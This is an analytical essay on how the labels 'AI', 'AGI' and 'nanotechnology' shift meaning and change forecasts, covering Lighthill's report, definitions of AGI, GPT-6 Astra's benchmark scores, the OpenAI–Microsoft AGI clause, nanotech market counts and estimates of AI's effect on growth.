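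John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", objected in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill's three categories left out the field's main scientific activity, the study of problem solving in its own right. Playing chess, for example, seems to require looking ahead "whether the apparatus is made of neurons or transistors". A researcher could learn about looking ahead from a chess program that was useless to industry and worked nothing like a brain. In an April 1974 draft, McCarthy (1974) also called Lighthill's definition of a robot idiosyncratic.

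Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, made a similar point in a reply printed with the report. He kept the letter B but said it should stand for "basic research". This gave the same projects a goal of their own, to find the general principles behind intelligent behaviour. He doubted that work on automation or the brain could flourish without them.

Lighthill's split begged the question because he assumed that category B existed to serve the other two categories and then criticised it for serving them badly. The four tests of goal, method, evidence and consequences can go wrong in the same way if an outsider decides a programme's goal without asking the people who work on it.

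Some of Lighthill's criticism doesn't depend on his categories, though. He blamed many of the disappointments on the "combinatorial explosion", the rapid growth in the number of possibilities a program has to consider. If every chess position allowed 30 moves, a program looking six moves ahead would face 729 million sequences, and one looking eight moves ahead would face more than 650 billion. Lighthill found that programs coped only when people had given them a lot of detailed knowledge about the problem, and that general-purpose problem solvers always did badly on actual problems. McCarthy replied that researchers had known about the explosion from the beginning. But he admitted that some had been over-optimistic and rated the field as "only moderately successful", so he and Lighthill disagreed more about the purpose of the results than about the results themselves.

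Lighthill declined to speculate beyond the year 2000, and his forecasts up to then were mixed. He thought computers would not read handwriting, but by the late 1990s neural networks developed by Yann LeCun and others at Bell Labs were reading the amounts on bank cheques. He was right that the century would end without a highly general system that could learn from a large body of knowledge. The computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, near the end of the 25 years his forecasts covered, was specialised for chess, which is the kind of success he expected.

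The break-up he predicted has since reversed. A single large language model can translate, write programs and solve mathematical problems, which gives some support to McCarthy's view that there was something general to study. There is less support for his view of how to make progress. He reported that most AI researchers thought they had to work out how to represent knowledge in a computer before machines could make much progress in acquiring it, but language models acquired a great deal of knowledge from text without anyone solving that problem first.

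Meanwhile, British researchers had to live with Lighthill's categories. According to an overview published online with Lighthill's report, the academic establishment lost confidence in AI for almost a decade. The next major British effort grew out of a 1982 meeting, and its organisers called the subject "Intelligent Knowledge-Based Systems".

### What "AI" covers now

At least four programmes are now called "AI": prediction from records, generative models, agents and robotics. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to a world where the only word for transport is "vehicle". The comparison fits some pairs of these programmes better than others.

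A prediction system learns from past cases, such as loans or hospital stays, to estimate how new ones will turn out. Its developers succeed if those estimates are accurate, which may take months or years to find out. Accuracy is difficult partly because records are incomplete. Two patients with identical files can recover at different speeds, and better software cannot supply the missing information.

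Generative models learn from very large collections of examples to continue text or produce images and sound. Researchers usually test them on questions with known answers, so they can check the results immediately. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 98 per cent on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*.

An AI agent is usually a generative model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, such as clicking a button or running a command, looks at the result and chooses again. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that Astra, working as an agent, scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor scored 65.7 per cent and took 75 minutes. No one could have predicted from Astra's mathematics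 score alone that it would manage only 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, a test of automating work that involves several steps.

Robots also have to deal with the physical world. Lighthill reported that laboratories were struggling to match even the coordination that an octopus can learn. McCarthy pointed out that an automatic landing system didn't need AI because it had radio signals and a clear runway, but that landing on an unprepared dirt strip would require noticing potholes and cows. He thought driving a car in ordinary surroundings would be harder still. Engineers have since made a good deal of progress on driving, and Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. But a robot has to get movement and timing right as well as words, and researchers have no collection of recorded movements comparable to the text on the internet.

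A chatbot and a loan-scoring system are very different technologies. Chatbots and agents are much more alike, because the same model often powers both, and a better model usually makes a better agent. Some robotics researchers also use language models to interpret instructions or plan. Progress in generative models is therefore good evidence about agents and weaker evidence about robots. None of this settles how dangerous agents are, which depends on what they can do and what access people give them.

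### Where "AGI" came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in "Nanotechnology and International Security", a paper Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote for a Foresight Institute conference in 1997. Gubrud was worried about how assemblers and advanced AI would affect the military balance between states, and he needed to distinguish the AI he had in mind from the specialised software of the time. He defined artificial general intelligence as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and could replace people in practically any industrial or military operation. He added that they need not be conscious.

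Hardly anyone took up the term from Gubrud. Around 2002 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel was looking for a title for a book about machines with broad intelligence, and Shane Legg, who had worked for him, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Neither knew of Gubrud's paper. The book came out in 2007, and an annual conference on AGI began the next year. Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010, and OpenAI put the term at the centre of its charter in 2018.

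Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* describes the early enthusiasts as an iconoclastic group who had kept going through the 1990s, when funding and interest were low. Goertzel recalls that anyone who talked about building real thinking machines was considered "a nutcase". The enthusiasts wanted a new term for much the same reason Drexler did. "AI" had come to mean a collection of specialised tools, and people who still had the original ambition needed a name for it.

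The meaning of "AGI" then became less clear too. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who say "AGI" now mean what he would call superintelligence, or are asking whether a machine is conscious or has a soul. Gubrud had ruled out the question of consciousness in 1997. The pioneers did expect machines to exceed human intelligence one day, but Goertzel calls the human level "an arbitrary point".

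Agüera y Arcas separates a system's generality from its level of ability. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but can do nothing else, while the first large language models could attempt almost any request but could barely write a coherent sentence. The distinction is useful because people who confuse the two will think that a system must be highly capable to be general, or that a highly capable system must be general.

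### What the definitions measure

In a 2023 essay, Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that AGI had already arrived. They relied mainly on breadth, since the language models of the time could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas thinks language is special in this respect because a model has to learn a lot about the world to predict the next word well, and people can then ask it about anything. Human brains work differently, since some people who lose their language after brain damage can still play chess or compose music. That doesn't refute his claim about machines, but he can't support the claim by comparison with people.

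Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Legg, proposed a grid in 2023 that rates an AI system's breadth and performance separately. A system is "competent" if it does at least as well as the median skilled adult, "expert" at the 90th percentile and "virtuoso" at the 99th. These ratings can apply to one narrow task or to most non-physical tasks. They put ChatGPT at the lowest general level, "emerging". With the grid, people can call a chess program superhuman without implying that it is close to AGI. But Morris and her colleagues didn't specify a set of tasks, so two people can still disagree about where a system belongs on the grid.

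François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, argued in 2019 that intelligence should be measured by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much it has practised. On this view, someone who learns chess in a week has shown more intelligence than a machine that plays better after millions of games. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs his tests, gives a shorter version in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, defining AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

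OpenAI's charter, which Business Standard quotes, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This defines AGI by its output, regardless of how the system learned or whether it resembles a mind. The definition is hard to apply because someone has to decide which work counts, how to weigh one job against another, and whether a machine outperforms a person if it is cheaper but makes odd mistakes.

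In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and a large group of co-authors took a different approach, using a theory of human cognitive abilities from psychology to list ten areas, including mathematics, visual processing and the storage of long-term memories. Each area is worth 10 per cent, and a system with the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult would score 100 per cent. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 a little under 60. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories, a deficit that would severely disable a person and that cannot be seen from the total alone.

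Judah Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues want to abandon the term AGI. They argue in a 2026 paper, summarised in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"*, that human intelligence is specialised and that people don't notice because they can't see their own blind spots. In their example, Magnus Carlsen seems brilliant at chess only by comparison with other humans. They conclude that true generality is impossible because, under the "No Free Lunch" theorem, no algorithm is best across all possible problems. They also argue that a definition limited to what humans can do isn't general.

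Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had already answered a similar argument by saying that it confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. His argument is stronger, because the theorem covers every logically possible problem, including ones with no pattern to find, and a machine that failed at those could still learn medicine, law and plumbing. The paper is right that a brain can handle only "an infinitesimal fraction" of possible problems, but that leaves open whether it can handle most of the ones that matter.

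Their replacement term, "superhuman adaptable intelligence", refers to a system that can learn to outperform humans at anything important they do and can also do tasks that humans can't. They would judge it by how quickly it learns. That is close to Chollet's idea, so the new term may be a jangle, a second name for much the same thing. Somebody would also have to decide which tasks are "important".

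Alongside this proposal, the paper argues against language models on the grounds that their errors multiply as their output gets longer. If a model gets each word right 99.9 per cent of the time, the chance of a thousand correct words in a row is about 37 per cent. As with the carbon atoms at CBN, this calculation assumes that nothing corrects the errors. A reader can accept the proposed definition without accepting this argument.

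| Definition | What it mainly measures | What would count | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Breadth | Open-ended tasks that nobody trained the system for | Very weak systems can qualify |
| Morris and colleagues | Breadth and level, separately | A chosen percentile of skilled adults on most non-physical tasks | No agreed set of tasks |
| Chollet; ARC Prize | Learning efficiency | Learning any human skill as efficiently as a human | Unclear which costs to count |
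| OpenAI's charter | Economic output and autonomy | Outperforming humans at most valuable work | Hard to test across whole jobs |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Cognitive profile | Matching a well-educated adult in ten areas | A total can hide a serious gap |
| Goldfeder and colleagues | Speed of adaptation | Learning to exceed humans at anything important | "Important" is undefined |

A system could meet the first definition and fail all the others, so a forecast of when AGI will arrive is hard to interpret unless the forecaster has chosen one definition.

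### Did AGI arrive in September 2026?

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that Greg Brockman, the company's president, ended a press briefing with the words quoted in the title. He had said that people might look back on Astra as the model that marked AGI's arrival. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies* (Asianet Newsable) quotes him as adding, "For me personally, I do think we're there".

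This was weaker than many of the headlines. As Business Standard noted, OpenAI did not formally claim AGI in its launch materials. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term" days before. Brockman also wrote that the AGI era was beginning "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one", in a post quoted by Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026). Because his claim could be about any of three models, it can't depend much on the test results of one of them.

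Jensen Huang, whose company sells the chips that train such models, said outright that AGI had arrived. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the AI industry, complained that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus offered a definition with ten criteria and said that Astra met only one or two. His choice of criteria is also debatable, but stating them lets people see what they are debating.

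OpenAI's own definition, in its charter, requires a system to be "autonomous" and to outperform people at most economically valuable work. Astra can work with less supervision than earlier models, but there is much less evidence that it meets the second requirement. Its score of 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench doesn't suggest that it does, though this is inconclusive without a human score for comparison. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026), from a personal newsletter, points out that the launch materials left out GDPval, OpenAI's own test of economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations. The omission proves nothing about Astra, and even a high score would have covered only single tasks, whereas most people are paid to do a job for months.

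### Two scores on one test

The figure that attracted most attention came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple games without instructions. The player must explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then reach that goal. ARC Prize reported two scores for Astra, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent.

The difference comes mostly from the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only what it wrote in its notes. In the Provider Adapter harness, Astra also kept its hidden reasoning between requests, and the system condensed long conversations so Astra could keep using earlier work.

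The two runs differed in reasoning effort as well as in the harness, although Business Standard wrote that nothing else had changed. The lower score came from Astra's "max" setting for reasoning effort and the higher one from its "high" setting. The scores were 62.7 and 98.6 per cent at "max", and 54.8 and 99.9 per cent at "high". The harness makes a bigger difference at "high" than in the headline figures.

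Journalists also compared scores from different harnesses. The Next Web acknowledged in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage had compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent scored by Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7 per cent, still about eight times as high.

It is less clear which score better measures general intelligence. People playing a game remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so a test that removes this memory from a machine may be harder for the machine than for them. But ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, where it has all the information it needs and must decide what to write down. Hendrycks and colleagues had warned that a model can use a long working memory to disguise its inability to store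 lasting memories. The adapter may be a workaround of that kind, though an effective workaround is good enough for anyone who wants to know what the product can do.

Astra also did well on efficiency. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. With the adapter, Astra at its "max" setting used fewer actions than that median on 96 per cent of levels. This surprised the foundation, which had expected efficiency to keep separating humans from machines. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes the foundation's Greg Kamradt as saying that the model was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark", a claim that covers only performance on that test.

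By other measures Astra was far less efficient than a person. ARC Prize estimates that a human brain uses less than a tenth of a cent's worth of electricity per game, while Astra's cheapest run through the set of games cost more than $17,000. OpenAI had trained it using more than 100,000 specialised chips. Counting moves in a new game leaves out such previous experience, which Chollet's 2019 definition takes into account.

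ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the foundation had said at their launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It therefore did not change its standard after the result.

### Three researchers, three standards

Agüera y Arcas, Goertzel and Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, gave Musser different assessments. Agüera y Arcas takes generality as the threshold and thinks language models crossed it years before Astra. Bach thinks today's machines don't yet deserve the "G" in AGI. He says a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a human and would have read far less, yet would learn and reason much better. He wants efficiency across a system's entire training, so Astra's efficient play in the ARC games wouldn't satisfy him.

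These two could agree on every fact about Astra and still disagree about whether it is AGI. Bach's standard is also so demanding that no human would meet it.

Goertzel has been using Astra and says that it does only what he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. This is partly a factual claim, and there is some evidence against it. Fried reports that Astra helped to improve a result about the gaps between prime numbers, though "helped" could mean a lot or very little. Under OpenAI's charter, however, Goertzel's complaint almost counts in Astra's favour, because an employer would normally say that a worker who does the same job much faster outperforms the others, with or without a creative spark.

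### The AGI clause

For several years, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology also depended on the definition of AGI. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and received rights to sell its technology, but only until OpenAI reached AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the wording from then on. The charter's definition was too vague for a contract of this size. According to documents reported by The Information in 2024, the two companies had agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits, the most that its earliest investors could claim.

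A profit figure is easier to check than "most economically valuable work", although the profits a system is able to generate are harder to verify than those it has earned. But profit is a poor measure of intelligence. A company could earn $100 billion from a narrow product, such as software that places advertisements, while a very general system might lose money because competitors gave theirs away. The European Commission made a similar trade-off when it defined nanomaterials by size, which is easy to check but a poor guide to hazard.

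The companies changed the procedure in October 2025. Under the terms set out by Microsoft (2025), an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. A good deal depended on the panel:

- OpenAI would go on paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods at that point, or in 2030 if that came first.
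- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology would also last only until AGI, though it would keep a licence to models and products until 2032 in any case.

OpenAI therefore had a financial reason to say that AGI had arrived, and Microsoft had one to deny it.

The latest form of the agreement, which Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April, removes most of this conflict. OpenAI's payments continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison concludes that the clause is no longer in effect. That is the natural reading, though the companies have published only a summary of the terms.

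Brockman welcomed the AGI era 129 days later. Tech Trenches compares the two dates and suggests that OpenAI turned a testable claim into an untestable mood. The incentives suggest that the timing was not calculated. Under the 2025 terms, a verified declaration of AGI would have ended OpenAI's revenue payments, but by September it would not have reduced them. The new agreement let OpenAI talk about AGI without having to convince a panel, and Brockman could leave each listener to decide what he meant.

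## How the boundary of a label changes economic figures

OpenAI and Microsoft defined "AGI" by a sum of money because the term alone was too vague for a contract. A sum of money makes a term precise only if people agree on what to count, and they often don't when the label is broad. In the mid-2010s, for example, the world market for nanotechnology was worth about $34 billion by one count and more than $1 trillion by another.

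### The trillion-dollar forecasts

The earlier of the two best-known forecasts, $1 trillion a year by 2015, comes from *Societal Implications of Nanoscience and Nanotechnology* (2001), which Mihail Roco and William Bainbridge edited after a workshop in September 2000. The volume gives separate forecasts for several industries, including about $340 billion a year for nanostructured materials, $300 billion for semiconductors and $180 billion for drugs. Roco (2003) explained in *Broader societal issues of nanotechnology* that the total was based on research that companies in the United States, Japan and Western Europe were already doing, so it did not include Drexler's factories.

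The volume also forecast 2 million nanotechnology workers. Roco derived that number from the market forecast by assuming that each worker would produce $500,000 a year, so it isn't separate evidence.

It was never very clear what the trillion dollars measured. Roco (2001), in *International Strategy for Nanotechnology Research and Development*, called it "industrial production" in the summary and the value of products "affected by nanotechnology" in the main text. Two years later he wrote of products in which nanotechnology would "play a key role". By 2009 the British research councils were saying, in a passage reprinted by Rip and Voß, that products incorporating nanotechnology would "contribute US$1 trillion to the global economy". Most people would take a contribution to mean wealth that would not otherwise exist, but a product affected by nanotechnology could sell just as well without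 it.

A white paper from Cientifica, a British consulting firm, gave the NSF's jobs forecast as 200 million instead of 2 million.

The second forecast came from Lux Research, a New York advisory firm. According to the announcement, *$2.6 trillion in products will incorporate emerging nanotechnology* (Pharmaceutical Processing World, 2004), sales of products incorporating emerging nanotechnology would rise from $13 billion in 2004 to $2.6 trillion in 2014, or 15 per cent of the world's manufacturing output. Lux had modelled 42 types of product and interviewed more than 100 people in the field. The National Research Council discussed the forecast in its 2006 review but could not verify its basis. The number also appeared in a Lux text on the website of the Senate Commerce Committee.

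### A $30,000 car with a $30 coating

Lux counted along what it called a value chain. The chain starts with nanomaterials, such as nanoparticles, which go into "nanointermediates", such as coatings and memory chips. These go into finished goods, such as cars and computers. Take a $30,000 car with a $30 nano-coating, and suppose that the coating contains $3 worth of nanoparticles. There are at least five ways to say how much nanotechnology the carmaker has sold:

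| What to count | Amount per car |
|---|---|
| The nanoparticles | $3 |
| The coating | $30 |
| The extra that buyers pay for a coated car | Perhaps $100 |
| The carmaker's value added (price minus bought-in parts and materials) | Perhaps $10,000 |
| The whole car | $30,000 |

The last answer is 10,000 times the first, and Lux's $2.6 trillion is the last kind of total. Lux expected sales of basic nanomaterials to be only $13 billion in 2014, or 0.5 per cent of that total. It put value added at $920 billion, but even that would include work unrelated to nanomaterials, such as fitting the seats. The NSF volume had no comparable figure for raw nanomaterials, since its $340 billion covered a much wider range of materials and processes.

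The premium buyers pay is often the most informative of the five measures. UPI's *Nano World* (2006) reported Lux's finding that products using nanotechnology cost on average 11 per cent more than comparable ones. Lux counted more than $30 billion of such goods in 2005, so buyers were paying roughly $3 billion for the improvement. At the same premium, the $2.6 trillion would fall to about $260 billion. This measure can be too low, because if every carmaker adopts the coating, competition may remove the premium even though drivers still benefit from the better paint.

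Michael Berger criticised whole-product counting in Nanowerk's *Debunking the trillion dollar nanotechnology market size hype*. He compared nanoparticles with colour pigments, which have sales of $2 billion to $3 billion a year in the United States. Pigments go into paint, ink, plastics, textiles and cosmetics, but nobody counts the total sales of these goods as the pigment market. Berger feared promoters would tell investors that a company needed only 0.1 per cent of a trillion-dollar market to earn a billion dollars. That argument would be wrong even if the forecast were right, because a company selling coatings cannot take a share of the money people spend on engines.

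In its announcement, Lux had similarly warned that nanotechnology was not an industry and advised executives to stop imagining a "mythical 'nanotechnology market'". Lux accurately labeled its total as sales of products incorporating nanotechnology. But it also compared that total with the combined size of the information technology and telecom industries, which invited people to treat the total as the size of an industry.

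IEEE Spectrum's *Sales figures for nanomaterials constitute just one economic metric of nanotechnology* defended the larger figures. The post conceded that a little nanotechnology in a car's paint doesn't justify counting the whole car, but argued that a few pennies' worth of nanoparticles in a drug can be different, because the drug may depend on them. Lux mentioned one product of each kind. The Chevrolet Impala had a component containing nanoparticles, but people would have bought the car anyway. Merck's anti-nausea drug Emend contains an ingredient that dissolves poorly, and grinding it into nanoparticles lets the body absorb it from a capsule.

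The defence is right that material sales alone can be far too low a measure of nanotechnology's contribution, but that doesn't justify crediting nanotechnology with all the revenue from Emend. The drug also depends on its active molecule and on clinical trials, and crediting each of these with the full price would give a total several times what patients paid. A better measure is how much less the product would be worth if the best available substitute replaced the nanotechnology. The difference is close to nothing for the Impala, but may be a large part of the price for Emend.

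### Whether to count chips

Totals also depend on how new a technology must be to be counted. Lux distinguished "emerging" nanotechnology from "established" nanotechnology, meaning decades-old manufacturing processes that happened to produce nanoscale features. Its examples of established nanotechnology included some metal alloys and microchips with features smaller than 100 nanometres. According to the National Research Council, Lux counted $158 billion of nanotechnology products in 2004, of which $146 billion, or 92 per cent, were established.

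Yet Lux expected electronics to dominate growth up to 2009, as chips made with "new nanoscale processes" came to market. The forecast therefore depended heavily on which chips counted as emerging rather than established, in an industry that changes its processes every few years.

Cientifica forecast the size of the nanotechnology market in 2015 with and without semiconductors and electronics. Jusko (2007), in *Nano growth*, gives the figures as $2.95 trillion with them and $1.5 trillion without, so including them nearly doubled the forecast.

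Two firms independently forecast a market worth trillions of dollars, but they were forecasting different things. Cientifica expected drugs and health care to make up about 80 per cent of the market in 2015, or about $1.2 trillion if that percentage refers to the total without chips. Lux later forecast $3.1 trillion for the same year. According to the American Ceramic Society, this included $1.8 trillion in materials and manufacturing and $940 billion in electronics, which left about $360 billion for health care and everything else.

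### What later counts found

In June 2009 Lux Research cut its 2015 forecast for products containing nanotechnology by 21 per cent, to $2.5 trillion. *Economy Blunts Nanotech's Growth* (2009) attributes the cut to the recession, which had reduced demand for several kinds of these products. Because the forecast counts the value of whole products, the total can fall when people buy fewer cars, even if a nanotechnology coating used on them works as well as ever and more carmakers are using it.

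The early part of Lux's forecast was fairly accurate. In 2004, Lux predicted a market of $292 billion for 2009, and Roco (2011), in *The long view of nanotechnology development*, put the 2009 market at about $250 billion.

On 25 February 2014 the NSF announced the results of a new Lux survey. Lab Manager's *Market report on emerging nanotechnology now available* gives worldwide revenue from nano-enabled products as $339 billion in 2010, $731 billion in 2012 and more than $1 trillion in 2013. By this count, revenue reached the NSF's forecast level two years early. Lux's own forecast of $2.6 trillion in 2014 was much less accurate, since revenue would have had to grow about two and a half times in one year to reach it.

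This was a fairly easy test of the NSF's forecast. Bergeson & Campbell's *NSF Announces Availability of Market Report on Emerging Nanotechnology* (2014) calls the study independent, but the NSF and the NNI's coordination office had funded it, and Lux had been publishing trillion-dollar forecasts for a decade. Revenue also more than doubled in two years, which is hard to explain by new sales alone. Some of the increase probably came from existing products that began to be counted. When a phone maker switches to a chip that counts as emerging nanotechnology, the full price of every phone enters the total.

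Narrower counts gave much smaller figures. BCC Research forecast that in 2015 nanomaterials would bring in nearly $19.6 billion, specialised tools more than $6.8 billion and nanodevices nearly $234 million, for a total of less than $27 billion. ACerS Bulletin's *Nanotechnology market expected to reach $90.5B by 2021* later put the 2015 market for nanotechnology products at about $34.3 billion, which is above BCC's forecast but about 3 per cent of the NSF's $1 trillion figure.

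The trillion-dollar total is useful to someone who wants to know how many factories handle nanoscale materials, but the narrow count is much better for an investor in a company that makes carbon nanotubes. None of the totals measures how much richer nanotechnology made people. That would require a comparison with what they would have bought without it.

### Pooling probabilities

Berger noticed that people first hear that nanotechnology will be revolutionary and produce nanorobots, then that experts disagree about whether this will happen, and then that nanotechnology will soon be a market of almost three trillion dollars. But none of the market reports included products built atom by atom, because nobody could put a value on them. The forecast that gives people confidence therefore covers a different programme from the one that excites them.

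An invented example shows how much difference this can make. Programme A has a 90 per cent chance of yielding $20 billion, and programme B has a 2 per cent chance of yielding $5 trillion. The expected value of each is its payoff multiplied by its probability:

- Programme A: 90% × $20 billion = $18 billion
- Programme B: 2% × $5 trillion = $100 billion
- Together: $118 billion

Now suppose both programmes have the same name. An analyst hears that the technology has a 90 per cent chance of success and that success would be worth $5.02 trillion, and multiplies the two to get about $4.5 trillion. This is 38 times the correct figure. Using the average of the two probabilities, 46 per cent, gives $2.3 trillion, which is still far too high.

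A sceptic can make the opposite mistake by giving both programmes B's 2 per cent chance of success. The expected value is then about $100 billion, which is close to the right answer even though the sceptic has badly underestimated programme A, which will very probably work. If the two programmes are independent, there is an 88 per cent chance that A succeeds and B fails, in which case the actual result is $20 billion.

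Considering the programmes separately also shows which evidence to look for. Proof that A will work would raise the total expected value by only $2 billion, whereas evidence that raised B's chance of success from 2 per cent to 3 per cent would add $50 billion. Although A will produce most of the news, a funder interested in the total should therefore spend most of its effort studying B.

Sometimes a success in A is evidence about B, as DNA origami is to some extent for APM. Suppose B's chance would be 2.2 per cent if A worked and 0.2 per cent if it didn't. B's overall chance is still 2 per cent, so the total is still $118 billion. Once A has worked, B is worth $110 billion instead of $100 billion. An analyst can therefore include this connection in the calculation, which adds $10 billion after A succeeds, whereas pooling added more than $4 trillion.

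### Changing the question

A figure can also change because the survey question changes. The US Census Bureau regularly surveys businesses, and it used to ask whether they had used AI in producing goods or services during the previous two weeks. The share answering yes rose from under 4 per cent in September 2023 to about 10 per cent in late 2025. The bureau then began asking about the use of AI in any business function, and the share was about 18 per cent in November 2025 and 22 per cent by July 2026.

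A furniture maker whose office manager writes emails with a chatbot could reasonably answer no to the old question and yes to the new one. On the new wording, adoption rose by about a fifth, from 18 to 22 per cent. Comparing the 10 per cent from the old question with the 22 per cent from the new one makes it look as if adoption more than doubled in less than a year.

Eight of the twelve percentage points appeared when the wording changed. Some of those eight may be real growth, but probably not much, since the figure under the old wording had taken two years to rise about six points.

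The broader question is reasonable for a technology that people use for office work in every kind of business. The older wording came closer to measuring whether AI had changed how firms make what they sell. Because the two questions measure different things, joining the two series into one line is a mistake.

Both versions also count a business as either using AI or not, much as Lux counted whole cars. A shop where one employee tried a chatbot adds as much to the total as a similar firm that has automated half of its customer service. The question also covers most of what "AI" can mean, so a business may answer yes because of a chatbot, voice recognition or a system that predicts sales. In a 2025 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, 88 per cent of respondents said their organisations regularly used AI in at least one business function. Many of these organisations were large, whereas most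 American businesses are small.

### How much could AI add to growth?

Economists who study the effect of AI on growth mostly try to estimate how much more the economy will produce, rather than adding up sales. That is closer to what people want to know, but the estimates still range from almost no effect to growth about ten times as fast as today's. The debate centers on three estimates from 2023 and 2024.

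*The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* (Goldman Sachs, 2023) is about generative AI. The bank's economists examined the tasks in each occupation and estimated that AI could eventually do about a quarter of current American work. They expected most workers to use AI for part of their job, and those it replaced to find other work. Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, would then grow about 1.5 percentage points a year faster than otherwise for ten years, starting once adoption is widespread.

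Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, reached a much lower figure in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He used a standard result called Hulten's theorem, which says that the gain to the whole economy is roughly the share of the economy affected multiplied by the average cost saving there. His calculation has three steps:

1. AI could help with about 20 per cent of tasks, weighted by their economic value.
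2. It would be profitable to use AI for only 23 per cent of these within ten years, which leaves 4.6 per cent of tasks.
3. The average cost saving would be about 14 per cent, and 14 per cent of 4.6 per cent is about 0.66 per cent.

The result is the increase in total factor productivity (output from a given amount of labour and capital) over the whole decade. Acemoglu thought even this estimate was probably too high, because the easiest tasks would come first. He left out revolutionary changes to science, which he considered unlikely to matter within ten years.

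In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, then at the research group Epoch AI, asked instead what would happen if AI could replace people at nearly all work. They concluded that economic growth of around 30 per cent a year was plausible, but that high confidence was unwarranted. They gave no fixed ten-year period, because the process would begin whenever such AI arrived.

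Erdil and Besiroglu's main argument is that an economy can manufacture AI workers. Suppose an AI worker costs $50,000 to build and earns its owner $50,000 a year. If owners spend 30 per cent of those earnings on more AI workers, the workforce grows by 30 per cent a year. More workers also produce more ideas, which make every worker more productive. This growth continues only while each new AI worker can earn about as much as the last. Erdil and Besiroglu discussed several things that might prevent it, including regulation and shortages of physical inputs.

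### Same AI, different economics

Goldman Sachs and Acemoglu were considering much the same technology. Goldman Sachs's extra 1.5 points a year would raise productivity by about 15 per cent over ten years, more than 20 times Acemoglu's 0.66 per cent. Very little of this gap comes from their estimates of how much work AI could do, since Goldman Sachs's quarter of all work is only about 1.3 times Acemoglu's 20 per cent.

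A larger part of the gap comes from which tasks are worth automating. Acemoglu's figure of 23 per cent lowers his result by a factor of more than four. The remaining factor of about four comes from the size of the saving on each task and what displaced workers do next. It also includes a difference in measurement, because labour productivity usually rises more than total factor productivity when firms invest in new equipment.

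The 23 per cent is the weakest number in Acemoglu's calculation. It comes from a study of computer vision by Maja Svanberg and colleagues, who asked when it would pay to replace human inspection with a system trained for one particular job. A bakery, for example, might have to spend a lot on a system that checks its ingredients. But most of the tasks in Acemoglu's 20 per cent involve language, and a company can use one general-purpose language model for thousands of them without retraining it. He applied evidence about one kind of AI to another, which probably made his estimate too low.

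His estimates of cost savings are also out of date. They come from experiments with writing and customer support that used language models from 2023 and earlier, before agents could work on a computer for most of an hour. Goldman's figure has a different weakness, since it assumes that firms will adopt AI widely but leaves open when. In 2024 the bank published the two views side by side and said it expected productivity to rise 9 per cent over the coming decade, with the rest of the gain to follow later.

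### Later estimates

In August 2025 Goldman still expected generative AI to raise labour productivity by about 15 per cent once firms had fully adopted it. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, was closer to Acemoglu. In September 2025 it estimated that generative AI would raise GDP by only 1.5 per cent by 2035, although it thought the technology could substantially affect about 40 per cent of GDP, roughly twice his share.

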